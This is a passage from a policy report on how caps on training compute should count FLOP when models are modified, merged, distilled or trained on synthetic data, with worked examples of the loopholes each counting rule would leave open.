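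The one-third threshold decides who is responsible for a model, but it would be a poor test of which compute counts. In this section's first example, the further 2.4e23 FLOP was 40% of the original training compute, which exceeds the threshold. If the developer had stopped at 1.6 trillion extra tokens, the addition would have been 32%, which is below it. The guidelines' section on modifiers also has no rule for adding up modifications by successive companies.

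California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3e25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A fixed compute threshold becomes less meaningful as models grow, since 3e25 FLOP is 30% of the training compute of a 1e26 model but only 3% of that of a 1e27 model. Pistillo and Villalobos also read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model already exceeded 1e26 FLOP. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9e25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 9e25, and had an uncovered model with a total of 1.8e26.

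Pistillo and Villalobos propose 15%, the only one of these figures with a published derivation. They wanted the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model. Using data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model, they put the normal variation in a model's test loss at about 1%. A drop of 2% is then large enough to be 95% confident that the improvement is real. They take loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a loss of 98% of the original requires compute to grow by a factor of

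0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The calculation appears to leave out the irreducible loss (E in Liew and Kato's formula), which more compute cannot reduce. If E made up half of a model's loss, a 2% drop in the total would require a 4% drop in the reducible part, and the same exponent would give an increase of about 31% instead of 14.4%. A larger share would raise the figure further. The derivation therefore supports the idea of a minimum detectable change better than it supports the specific figure of 15%.

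There is also evidence that the line is too high for some kinds of training. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10% extra compute and show that fine-tuning can greatly improve test scores, especially on narrow tasks. They also quote a report that one method drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. A particular skill can improve a great deal even when average loss on general text barely changes.

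One of their arguments for 15% does not carry over to a low cap. They argue that the rule would spare small organisations because, at 1e26 FLOP, they estimate that fine-tuning beyond the line would cost over $15 million. But MIRI estimates that a whole run of 1e24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. 15% of that is about $150,000, which many small companies could afford.

Whatever the percentage, the exempt steps have to be added up, as with the JRC study's 20% exemption. Suppose a regulator ignores any change below 15% of a model's current total and looks at each change separately. The 20-billion-weight model starts at 6e23 FLOP, and its developer adds 14% six times:

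| Step | True total (FLOP) | Official record (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00e23 | 6e23 |
| 1 | 6.84e23 | 6e23 |
| 2 | 7.80e23 | 6e23 |
| 3 | 8.89e23 | 6e23 |
| 4 | 1.01e24 | 6e23 |
| 5 | 1.16e24 | 6e23 |
| 6 | 1.32e24 | 6e23 |

Six steps of 14% each more than double the total, since 1.14 to the sixth power is about 2.19, and the total passes a cap of 1e24 at the fourth step. Pistillo and Villalobos anticipate this by applying their 15% threshold to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". Under their rule, the second step would bring the additions to 30%, and both would count. When a different company took the first step, the second company can add the two together only if the first recorded how much it added.

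Every addition, however small, should therefore enter the compute record. Small changes can still be exempt from advance approval or inspection, which account for most of the burden. A model already at the cap also needs some room for safety training. A fixed allowance above the cap, such as 5e22 FLOP, would provide this, as long as the allowance is also cumulative and later owners cannot claim it again. MIRI's separate limit for post-training serves a similar purpose for models that predate its agreement.

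### Whether all FLOP should count equally

A plain sum of training compute weights pretraining and reasoning training equally. Reasoning training is the later stage in which a model learns to work through problems step by step, largely by reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI argues, in a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, that equal weighting is misleading because reasoning training adds far more capability per FLOP.

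Their main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. Scores rise from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and argues that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed little. In a second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 10% to 71%.

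The OpenAI comparison is the weaker of the two. Epoch AI acknowledges that the compute figures are best guesses and that o1-high may not descend from GPT-4o. o1 also uses more compute per answer, which accounts for some of the gain. The benchmarks in both examples test mathematics and science, where answers are easy to score and reasoning training works well. Even so, the gains are large enough that two models with the same record could differ greatly in what they can do.

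A regulator could respond by giving reasoning FLOP a higher weight. With a weight of 10, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would count as twice its base model's pretraining, and its record would be 3 times the base model's instead of 1.2 times. But nobody knows the right weight, and it probably changes with the task, the base model and the amount of reasoning training already done. Epoch AI says that researchers poorly understand how the different uses of compute contribute to capability, and its own estimates of training compute are unweighted sums. Weights would also require inspectors to tell one kind of training from another, whereas an unweighted sum needs only the number of operations. Developers would have a reason to blur the difference, for example by mixing worked solutions into the pretraining data.

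The large gains from reasoning training, relative to the compute it uses, also depend on the base model. As Epoch AI notes, the method needs a strong pretrained model to start from, so the low-compute final stage relies on the high-compute first stage. This supports counting the parent's training compute in full. When setting the cap, regulators should consider what a developer could achieve with the best division of the permitted compute between the two stages, since developers under a cap will look for that division.

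The objection has more force against exemptions for small changes. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the training that produced o1-high falls below both the 15% and one-third thresholds. R1-Zero's training is above 15% but below a third. Pistillo and Villalobos derived their figure from pretraining loss, which is a poor measure of how much a model gains from learning to reason. An exemption from inspection based only on the share of compute would therefore cover some of the training that changes a model most. Reasoning training should need approval even when it adds only a few per cent to the record.

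## Merged weights and shared ancestors

Merging makes one model from several by computing each new weight from the parents' weights at the same position in the network. In the simplest version, for k parents with weights W1 to Wk,

merged weights = α1 × W1 + α2 × W2 + … + αk × Wk

where the proportions α add up to 1. This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each parent. Merging ten models of 20 billion weights therefore costs about 4e11 FLOP, as much as running the result on ten tokens. A rule that counted only new training would give the merged model a record near zero, even if each parent had used 6e23 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by counting the training behind merged weights. But a cap also has to settle how to add up parents that share an ancestor, as most merged parents do.

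### How developers merge models

Some merges combine checkpoints from a single run. Each batch of text pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so every checkpoint contains some noise. Averaging several nearby checkpoints cancels part of it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model whose released weights are an average of the run's last six checkpoints, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart. Developers more often reduce this noise by lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run, so that the weights move less at each step. *WSM* (2025) shows how to convert a schedule for lowering the learning rate into a roughly equivalent average of checkpoints.

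Other merges combine siblings, which are models fine-tuned separately from the same base. A developer might fine-tune one copy for mathematics and another for coding, then average their weights, hoping to get a model that does both.

A method called task arithmetic works with weight differences instead. As Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, explain, it subtracts the base's weights W0 from each fine-tuned model's weights, then adds the differences back to the base:

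merged weights = W0 + λ × [α1 × (W1 − W0) + α2 × (W2 − W0) + …]

Here λ scales the whole change. A positive α adds what a model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative α removes it. For example, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the base model on abusive text, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the base to make it less abusive. The developer still had to train the abusive copy, so the compute for that run belongs in the record.

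Developers can also combine separately trained models into a mixture-of-experts model, using each as an expert. The combined model has more weights than any parent and usually needs further training.

Averaging requires networks of the same shape and usually parents with a common ancestor. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network's first unit responds to dates and its second to names, while a network trained from different random weights has the reverse order. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them position by position produces two units that each respond half to dates and half to names. Hitit and colleagues note that merging models from different bases therefore requires aligning their units first. Siblings rarely have this problem, because they all start with the base's arrangement of units. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) add in *The Appeal and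 Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that the weights of models with the same starting point lie in a connected region of low loss, so mixtures of them also predict text well.

### Counting each training run once

Suppose a developer trains two branches from a base model that took 6e23 FLOP, using 1.5e23 FLOP on each, and then averages their weights. Each branch has a record of 7.5e23 FLOP. Applying the additive rule for reused weights to both parents gives the merged model a record of 1.5e24 FLOP, which counts the base twice. The developer used only 6e23 + 1.5e23 + 1.5e23 = 9e23 FLOP in total. A cap of 1e24 FLOP would therefore prohibit the merged model under the additive rule but allow it if the base were counted once.

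The second method is the right one, since no one performed the extra 6e23 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend it too. As an algorithm, it has three steps:

1. Follow every arrow in the lineage graph back from the merged checkpoint and list all the training runs that led to it.
2. Remove repeats, so that each run appears once, however many paths lead to it.
3. Add up the FLOP of the runs on the list, plus any compute spent on the merged model itself.

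If a merge uses two checkpoints from one run, the list has to divide the run at the earlier checkpoint, so that the part before it and the part between the two checkpoints each count once. Two separate runs on the same data both count, because the developer performed both and they produced different weights.

The rule requires more record-keeping than a chain of single parents does, where one number per checkpoint is enough. If two parents each have a total of 7.5e23 FLOP, the merged model's true total could be anywhere between 7.5e23, if both totals describe the same training, and 1.5e24, if the parents share no training. A compute record should therefore list each run with an identifier and a FLOP figure. When the list is missing, the regulator can use the plain sum as the pessimistic default.

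The two methods can give very different totals. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that uses about 12 billion weights on each token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.8e24 FLOP. The final base model is an average of checkpoints from the last 500 billion tokens of training. With a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, the average has about 20 parents. Adding their records gives about 3.6e25 FLOP, which would put the model well above the EU's 1e25 threshold for systemic risk, although the run itself used less than a fifth of the threshold.

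Merges of merges multiply the error. Radhakrishna, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker*, describe how a team at the software company ServiceNow built a reasoning model in stages. The last column shows how many times the base's compute would enter each record if the developer simply added the parents' records:

| Checkpoint | How the team made it | Times the base counts |
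|---|---|---|
| A | fine-tuned the base on a balanced dataset | 1 |
| B | fine-tuned the base on mostly mathematical data | 1 |
| C | averaged A and B | 2 |
| D | continued A with reinforcement learning | 1 |
| E | averaged C and D | 3 |
| F and G | continued E with reinforcement learning | 3 each |
| Final model | 30% E, 30% F and 40% G | 9 |

The base was itself an average of three checkpoints from one run, so the model that entered that run would count 27 times.

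### What merging adds to capability

Most measured gains in ability from merging models are far smaller than they would be if ability grew in proportion to the parents' compute. This makes it harder to defend counting every parent's compute in full.

The largest experiments averaged checkpoints from a single run. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, ByteDance's Seed team (2025) tested models with up to 200 billion weights, 20 billion of them active on each token. Averaging helped a great deal while the learning rate was still high. It raised the score of a model with 100 billion weights, 10 billion of them active, from 54.3 to 61.6 on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. The team also split a smaller model's run into two branches after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each on 250 billion more, keeping the learning rate constant in one and lowering it in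 the other. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints was better than the lowered-rate model at first, but the two were about equal by the end.

Averaging therefore seems to provide much the same benefit as lowering the learning rate, but earlier in the run. This fits NVIDIA's results, in which averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant, but the gap nearly disappeared once NVIDIA had lowered it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports tests of 22 merged checkpoints from the end of a run, after which the developers decided not to treat merging as a decisive source of capability. The count-once rule needs no further defence for these merges, because the total is the compute of the run up to its last merged checkpoint.

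Merging siblings adds compute from outside a single run. Hitit and colleagues took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets of 2 to 12 versions and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base and every individual version, and the average gain was generally below 1%. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also found little benefit in a small comparison. Adding a third specialist to one merged pair of 2-billion-weight models changed its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by at most a point and lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1 to 3 points.

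Larger gains appear when the parents have clearly different skills. ServiceNow's team credits training specialists and merging them with improvements of more than 7% on the 2024 AIME and more than 5% on a test of calling software functions. ByteDance's team cites a merge of a general model, WizardLM, with its mathematical sibling, WizardMath, which raised the GSM8K score from WizardLM's 2.2 to 66.3. Most of that gain is probably an ability that WizardMath already had. A cap should register this transfer, because the merged model acquired the skill without any new training and the compute behind it is in WizardMath's record.

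Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their full-counting rule will often overstate what a merged model can do, since merging tends to bring diminishing returns on compute. The overcount is still tolerable, because a developer can leave a branch that adds little out of the merge, and that branch is then no longer an ancestor. The overcount is also usually small. If each of 12 siblings took 1% of the base's compute, counting them all would add 12% of the base's compute to the record.

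The evidence is weakest for separately trained models joined as experts. Erben and colleagues base their largest-parent rule on an analogy with systems that route each question to one of several unchanged models, and cite no measurement of how much a joined model gains. Without such a measurement, there is little basis for an exception, so the count-once rule should apply here too. If the experts have no common ancestor, that means adding up all their training compute.

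### A parent with 1% of the weight

Suppose a developer has a model with a record of 9e23 FLOP, trains a branch from it with another 2e23, and mixes 1% of the branch back into the original. Counting the branch in full gives a record of 1.1e24, above a cap of 1e24. Counting it in proportion to its weight would add only 2e21. Proportional counting seems fairer, and a critic could object that the Commission's guidelines set no minimum share.

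But developers could easily exploit a proportional rule. Let M be the original model's weights and Δ the change produced by training the branch, so that the branch's weights are M + Δ. Before merging, the developer multiplies the change by 100, then gives the enlarged branch a weight of 1%:

0.99 × M + 0.01 × (M + 100 × Δ) = M + Δ

The result is identical to the fully trained branch, but its compute count is a hundredth of what it should be. The trick takes a few operations per weight, and the developer could repeat it after every further stage of training.

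Merging proportions are a poor guide to a parent's effect even when nobody is cheating. In one experiment in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a merge of two trained models solved 12 of 50 validation tasks with proportions of 25% and 75%, but 5 with proportions of 30% and 70%. The sample is small, so chance may explain part of the drop, but a proportional rule would treat the two merges as nearly the same. Any parent with a nonzero weight should therefore count in full.

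### A merge of a hundred adapters

Adapters show why removing repeats matters. Suppose a hundred developers each use 8e20 FLOP to train an adapter for the 20-billion-weight model, which has a record of 6e23 FLOP. Each adapter's record includes the base, so adding the hundred records gives 6e25 FLOP, 60 times the cap. Counting each run once gives 6e23 for the base and 8e22 for the adapters, or 6.8e23 in total.

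Even the extra 8e22 probably overstates what the adapters contribute. Liu and colleagues collected 958 user-published adapters for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested merges of them on 62 tasks. The base model's average accuracy was 0.467, and averaging all 958 adapters raised it to 0.495. A single new adapter, trained on 100 examples from the task being tested, reached 0.657. Adding 30 published adapters to the new one, in carefully tuned proportions, raised the score to 0.675, but adapters filled with random numbers did almost as well, at 0.672. The published adapters seem to have helped mainly by keeping the model from fitting the 100 examples too closely. Adapters trained on closely related tasks did transfer useful skills, so the result does not hold for every set of adapters.

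The compute behind merged adapters is hard to count because public adapters often come with little information about their training. If a regulator assigned a low default figure to each undocumented adapter, a developer could train an adapter with 1e23 FLOP, publish it anonymously and merge it back, and only the default would count toward the cap. The regulator could instead bar undocumented adapters from merges. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that developers would lose little, because training one adapter on a small amount of relevant data works better than collecting hundreds of others.

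### Training at several sites

A developer can divide a training run among several sites. Each site starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data. The sites periodically average their weights and continue training from the average. Each averaging step merges siblings, so the counting rule applies every time.

Suppose ten sites each use 1e21 FLOP between averages. Counting each run once adds 1e22 per round, which is what the sites used, and the model reaches a cap of 1e24 after 100 rounds. Adding the parents' records instead would multiply the total roughly tenfold each round. The record would be 1e22 after the first round, 1.1e23 after the second and 1.11e24 after the third, although the sites would have used 3e22 by then.

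Counting only the largest parent would record too little compute. Each round would add only one site's 1e21 FLOP to the record, so the developer could use 1e25 FLOP before the record reached 1e24. With a hundred sites, it could use 1e26. This is a strong reason not to extend Erben and colleagues' rule for joined experts to other merges, even though averaging across sites may be less efficient than training in one place.

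The list of runs would grow quickly, to 1,000 entries after 100 rounds at ten sites. The developer can shorten it by replacing all the entries that contributed to an average with one entry for their total. This is safe unless someone uses a single site's weights from before that average in another model, in which case the developer needs the original entries to work out which runs the two models share.

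## Distillation: training a student on a teacher's predictions

Distillation passes only a teacher's predictions to the student, whereas reuse and merging pass weights. The student can therefore start from random weights and differ in size from its teacher.

### How a student learns from predictions

In ordinary training, the target at each position is the token that actually comes next. Suppose a text reads "She poured the milk into a jug". After "into a", the training program gives "jug" a target probability of 1 and every other token a target of 0. A teacher reading the same words might give 35% to "jug", 30% to "glass", 20% to "bowl" and almost nothing to "violin". In distillation, those probabilities are the student's target. The loss at each position is

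loss = − the sum, over every token a in the vocabulary, of pT(a) × log pS(a)

where pT(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and pS(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Each position therefore provides a target for the whole vocabulary, which often has 100,000 tokens or more.

Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one. They can also flatten the teacher's probabilities with a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens count for more. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a paper from Apple and the University of Oxford, reports tests in which pure distillation without flattening worked about as well as any other setting. Researchers still disagree about why distillation helps. One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities for the wrong tokens carry information, for example that a glass is a more plausible container than a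 violin. Another is that the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than a single observed token.

Matching probabilities token by token requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, normally, a vocabulary shared by both models. Many companies sell access to a model's text but not to its full probabilities, so a developer who distils this way usually has the teacher's weights.

The teacher can make its predictions during the student's training or beforehand. For *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni ran the teacher first and stored its 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position. At six bytes per entry, doing this for 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 petabytes. Stored predictions need their own node in the lineage graph, like other datasets.

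### The three costs

Epoch AI names three uses of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Let PS and PT be the number of weights in the student and teacher, DS the number of tokens the student trains on, and DT the number the teacher trained on earlier. Then:

- student training ≈ 6 × PS × DS
- generation compute ≈ 2 × PT × DS
- teacher-training compute ≈ 6 × PT × DT

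Suppose a student with 8 billion weights trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6e22 FLOP. Its teacher has 70 billion weights, and running it on the same tokens takes 2.8e23 FLOP. The teacher's own training, also on 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4e23 FLOP. If only the student's training counts, its record is 9.6e22 FLOP. Adding the compute for running the teacher raises it to 3.8e23, and adding the teacher's training raises it to 1.2e24. Only the last figure exceeds a cap of 1e24. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which exclude the training of parent models, the record would be 3.8e23.

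Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many weights. In the example, the teacher has almost nine times as many, so generating its predictions takes nearly three times as much compute as training the student. If the 70-billion-weight teacher had trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have used 6.3e24 FLOP and the full count would be about 6.7e24 FLOP. The other two readings would stay the same because they leave out the teacher's training.

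### Distillation against ordinary training

Whether distillation gives a developer more capability per FLOP depends on which of these costs count. *Distillation Scaling Laws* has the most thorough test. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using separate parts of the text for teachers and students. They calculated the total cost as

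FLOP ≈ 3 × F(NS) × DS + F(NT) × (δrun × DS + δtrain × 3 × DT)

NS and NT are the numbers of weights in the two models, leaving out those that convert tokens into numbers. F(N) is the compute for one forward pass on one token, roughly 2N. The two δ terms are switches, which the researchers set to 0 or 1 to leave out or include the cost of running the teacher and the cost of training it. The last column applies each setting to the example above:

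| δrun | δtrain | Situation | Example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the teacher adds no cost | 9.6e22 |
| 1 | 0 | the teacher already exists or has other uses | 3.8e23 |
| 0 | 1 | the developer trains a teacher and stores its predictions for many students | 9.4e23 |
| 1 | 1 | the developer trains a teacher for one student | 1.2e24 |

The researchers compared distilled students with models of the same size trained directly on text. When the teacher's compute was not counted, distillation gave a lower loss for modest amounts of student training. With enough tokens or compute, ordinary training gave a lower loss than distillation, and larger students needed more training to reach that point. Ordinary training on unlimited text approaches the best possible model of a given size, but distillation does so only if the teacher suits the student perfectly.

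When total compute included the teacher's training, the best distilled student was always worse than a model trained directly with the same total compute. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since the opposite result would mean that imitating a model of the data works better than learning from the data.

Under full counting, a developer gains nothing on this measure by training a teacher for a single student. In the example, 1.2e24 FLOP would be enough to train the 8-billion-weight model directly on about 25 trillion tokens. Under either of the lower counts, the developer could get a better model per recorded FLOP by using distillation.

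This example calls for caution because it is larger than any run in the experiments and so relies on extrapolation. The researchers also allowed far more training text than exists when they calculated the best way to divide a budget. Direct training would need 25 trillion tokens, while the distilled student and its teacher would need 2 trillion each. A developer short of good text might choose distillation even if all the compute counted toward the cap.

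Training the teacher, running the teacher, and training the student can each take too much compute to ignore. For a student with fewer than about 3 billion weights and a total budget of about 1e21 FLOP, the best plan uses most of the budget to train the teacher. For a student of the same size and a budget of 1e25 FLOP, it divides most of the budget evenly between training the student and running the teacher. For students above about 10 billion weights, the best plan uses most of a small budget to train the student and divides a large budget roughly equally among all three.

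A rule that counts running the teacher but not training it would also encourage developers to build small teachers and train them for a very long time. A 10-billion-weight teacher trained on 14 trillion tokens takes 8.4e23 FLOP, the same as the 70-billion-weight teacher in the example. Running it on the student's 2 trillion tokens takes only 4e22 FLOP, so the student's record falls from 3.8e23 to 1.4e23. The smaller teacher may not be quite as good, but the developer could train it for longer without adding anything to the student's record.

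### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

The researchers fitted a formula for the student's loss, LS:

LS = LT + g × (A / NS^α + B / DS^β)^γ

LT is the teacher's loss, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The factor g depends on LT and on how LT compares with the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training tokens do not appear separately, because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore produce equally good students, even if one took twice as much compute to train, so teacher-training compute is only an indirect measure of what the student receives.

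As teachers improved, students of a fixed size improved up to a point and then got worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. The researchers explain it with a simple mathematical model in which the teacher and student each combine a limited number of patterns, and the size of the teacher's output is also limited. A teacher that has learned more patterns than the student can represent must spread its output over all of them. This weakens the patterns that the student can learn, so the student's error rises. In small experiments with simple networks, training the teacher on more data could cause the same effect as making it larger.

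In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many weights as the student, a rule of thumb based on tests with teachers of up to 2.8 billion weights. They then distilled two of Meta's Llama 2 models into 3-billion-weight students. The student of the 7-billion-weight model scored 22.5 on DROP, a reading test, but the student of the stronger 13-billion-weight model scored only 18.9.

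That comparison mixes two effects, because Zhang and colleagues made each student by pruning its teacher. They had to remove a larger share of the 13-billion-weight model, which probably did more damage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* provides better evidence about predictions alone. It treats the 2.5 rule as a special case that applies when each teacher's training is well matched to its size.

Because of the capacity gap, a worse student can have a higher compute record under full counting. A developer can avoid this by choosing a weaker teacher or an earlier checkpoint of the same teacher. The developer can also distil the large teacher into a medium-sized model, then distil that model into the student. Under a rule that traced ancestry back only one step, the medium-sized model would count as an ancestor but the large teacher would not.

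### When a student surpasses its teacher

Some students in the experiments reached a lower loss than their teachers. The fitted formula seems to rule this out, because with positive constants it can only add to the teacher's loss. The measured runs are therefore the better evidence. Other researchers have found the same effect when a weaker model trains a stronger one, and they call it weak-to-strong generalisation.

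A regulator therefore cannot assume that a student model is safe because its teacher was. This is a reason to add the student's own training compute to the compute it inherits. Counting only the larger of the two figures would ignore the possibility that the student's own training made it more capable than its teacher.

These results concern average loss on web text, which is a poor test of reasoning. The researchers expect similar patterns when students train on text written by a teacher, but they did not test this.

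### The energy used by whole pipelines

Generation compute is a large cost in practice too. For *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni measured the electricity used at each stage of fine-tuning models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. In one pipeline, the models learned from the stored predictions of a 32-billion-weight teacher. In another, they trained directly on the original answers in the datasets. All runs used the same type of chip. The figures for the main stages are in kilowatt-hours:

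| Student's weights | Running the teacher | Training the distilled student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Students needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | about 10 |
| 7 billion | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 5 to 6 |
| 13 billion | 11.0 | 30.1 | 33.2 | about 4 |

The distilled students needed less energy for their own training because they stopped improving sooner. But running the teacher took far more energy than this saved, unless several students shared the stored predictions. With preparation and testing included, running the teacher accounted for 65% of the smallest student's total energy and 26% of the largest student's. These figures exclude the teacher's original training.

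Distillation brought little benefit. On five benchmarks, the smallest distilled student retained 70% of the teacher's performance on average, compared with 69% for ordinary fine-tuning. The larger distilled students retained 78% and 82%, while their ordinary counterparts retained 90% and 99%. The ordinary models may have had an advantage because some of the original answers in the mathematics dataset probably came from another model. For that dataset, the paper cites a work whose title describes a "distilled reasoning dataset".

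The compute used to generate a set of predictions should count in full toward each student trained on them, however many there are. If the developer later merges two of those students, that compute enters the merged model's record once.

Electricity use is also an imperfect substitute for a FLOP count. The largest student had 13 times as many weights as the smallest but used less than six times as much energy in training. The runs stopped at different points, and small models often use a large chip less efficiently.

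### Learning from an unfinished teacher

Developers can train a student while its teacher is still in training, a method called codistillation. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, and that one of them, Maverick, was codistilled.

Training the teacher and student together can eliminate the separate compute for generating predictions. Suppose the two models in the earlier example train on the same 2 trillion tokens at the same time. The teacher already makes a forward pass on every token to train itself, and the student can use those predictions without any extra teacher compute. This reduces the total from 1.2e24 to 9.4e23 FLOP, which brings the student just below the cap under full counting. The lower total is correct because the teacher ran only one set of forward passes.

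If a rule counted generation but not the teacher's training, the developer could argue that the forward passes belonged to the teacher's training and report only 9.6e22 FLOP for the student instead of 3.8e23. Such a rule should therefore count forward passes whose predictions a student uses, even if they also served to train the teacher.

If a teacher supplies predictions while it is still training, the student's lineage should include the teacher's training compute up to the last checkpoint that supplied them. Any later training of the teacher has no effect on the student, so that compute should be left out of the student's record.

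Erben and colleagues give rules for frozen teachers and for models that improve each other, but not for a teacher that is still being trained and learns nothing from its student.

### On-policy distillation

In the methods so far, the student learns from text that it did not write. When people use the student, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation prepares it for this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads the answer and gives a probability for each token the student chose. The training signal for a token is

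signal = log pT(token) − log pS(token)

If the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, the signal is positive and training makes the student more likely to choose it again. A negative signal makes the token less likely.

For each token, generating it with the student takes 2PS FLOP, training the student on it takes 6PS, and scoring it with the teacher takes 2PT. With the 8-billion-weight student, the 70-billion-weight teacher and 100 billion tokens, generation takes 1.6e21 FLOP, training takes 4.8e21 and scoring takes 1.4e22. The total is about 2e22 FLOP, and running the teacher accounts for more than two thirds of it. The teacher's compute clearly counts under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, because the teacher's scores depend on what the student has just generated and would be of little use to another model.

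The teacher's training is harder to classify, as a recent experiment shows. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that a teacher can solve a problem well by itself but struggle to continue a student's flawed attempt. They therefore gave a 4-billion-weight teacher extra reinforcement learning before distillation, rewarding it when it completed the student's partial solutions with a correct final answer. The teacher then trained a 1.7-billion-weight student by scoring the student's tokens and occasionally writing short passages of the solution.

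The student's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 47.7%. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 30.8%, and standard on-policy distillation reached 39.4%. Much of the improvement over the standard method probably came from the passages the teacher wrote. A rival method that also used such passages reached 45.4%, even though its teacher had practised only on whole problems.

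Ma and colleagues report that their student needed 16.4 GPU-hours of training, compared with 18.8 for the rival method. These figures exclude the extra training the researchers gave the teacher specifically to improve the student. If a cap also excluded teacher-training compute, a developer could move compute-intensive reinforcement learning from the student to the teacher and transfer the results in a final stage that uses less compute.

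It is unclear whether these two models count as improving each other in Erben and colleagues' sense. The teacher practised on the student's text, and the student then learned from the teacher. But the teacher also helped another student, with 0.6 billion weights, without having practised on that student's text, so its training was useful to more than one model.

### Models that only give scores

The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this an important omission from current rules, because labs may generate millions of answers to build a reward model, and the quality of its scores affects what the student learns. It notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody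 has published how much the verifier contributed.

A definition of ancestry could reasonably exclude reward models, because the student writes the answers and the reward model only scores them. For some tasks, an ordinary program can produce the same score by checking a mathematical result or running code, and that program has no training compute.

Erben and colleagues add a measurement objection in their case study of auxiliary models, which help train other models. Even if developers disclosed all the compute behind an auxiliary model, it would be very hard to tell how much of that compute improved the data. Even if researchers could measure the resulting gain in ability, they would have no reliable way to convert it into FLOP. In the study's main example, a stage of training on graded answers raised Tülu 405B's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Adding the full training compute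 of a large grading model for a three-point gain would greatly overstate the grading model's contribution.

Under the test that Erben and colleagues propose, the compute used to run a scoring model still counts if the model scores answers that the student has just generated. This can be a substantial amount, because a reward model that processes every answer uses as much compute as a teacher of the same size.

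The difficulty with exempting reward models from a cap is that a teacher can act as one. Adding up the on-policy signals for all the tokens in an answer gives a single number:

log pT(answer) − log pS(answer)

A developer could use this number as an ordinary reward. Training on it would still move the student towards the teacher's predictions, though more slowly, because one number is not enough to tell which tokens raised or lowered the score. If the cap counted the training of teachers but not of reward models, developers would have a strong reason to call their teachers reward models.

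Scoring models should therefore appear in the lineage graph as ancestors, and the compute used to run them on a student's answers should count in full. Their training compute should follow the same rule as that of other teachers. This would often add little, because if a developer builds a reward model from the student's base model, the student's record already includes the base and only the reward model's extra training is new. The hard case is a very large outside model that grades a few thousand answers, where counting all of its training compute would add far more than the grades could plausibly be worth.

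## Synthetic data: training on text another model wrote

Developers can train a model on text another model wrote, without the probabilities behind that text, and they now generate such text in bulk. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes Microsoft's phi-1.5, which was trained partly on about 20 billion newly generated tokens of "textbook-like" material. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset, with about 400 billion tokens in total, for phi-4, a later model in the same family.

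### From prompt to training text

Phi-4's data went through four steps:

1. The developers wrote prompts around "seeds" of human text, such as passages from web pages, books and code.
2. A generator model turned each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a worked solution. In some cases it then criticised its own draft and rewrote it.
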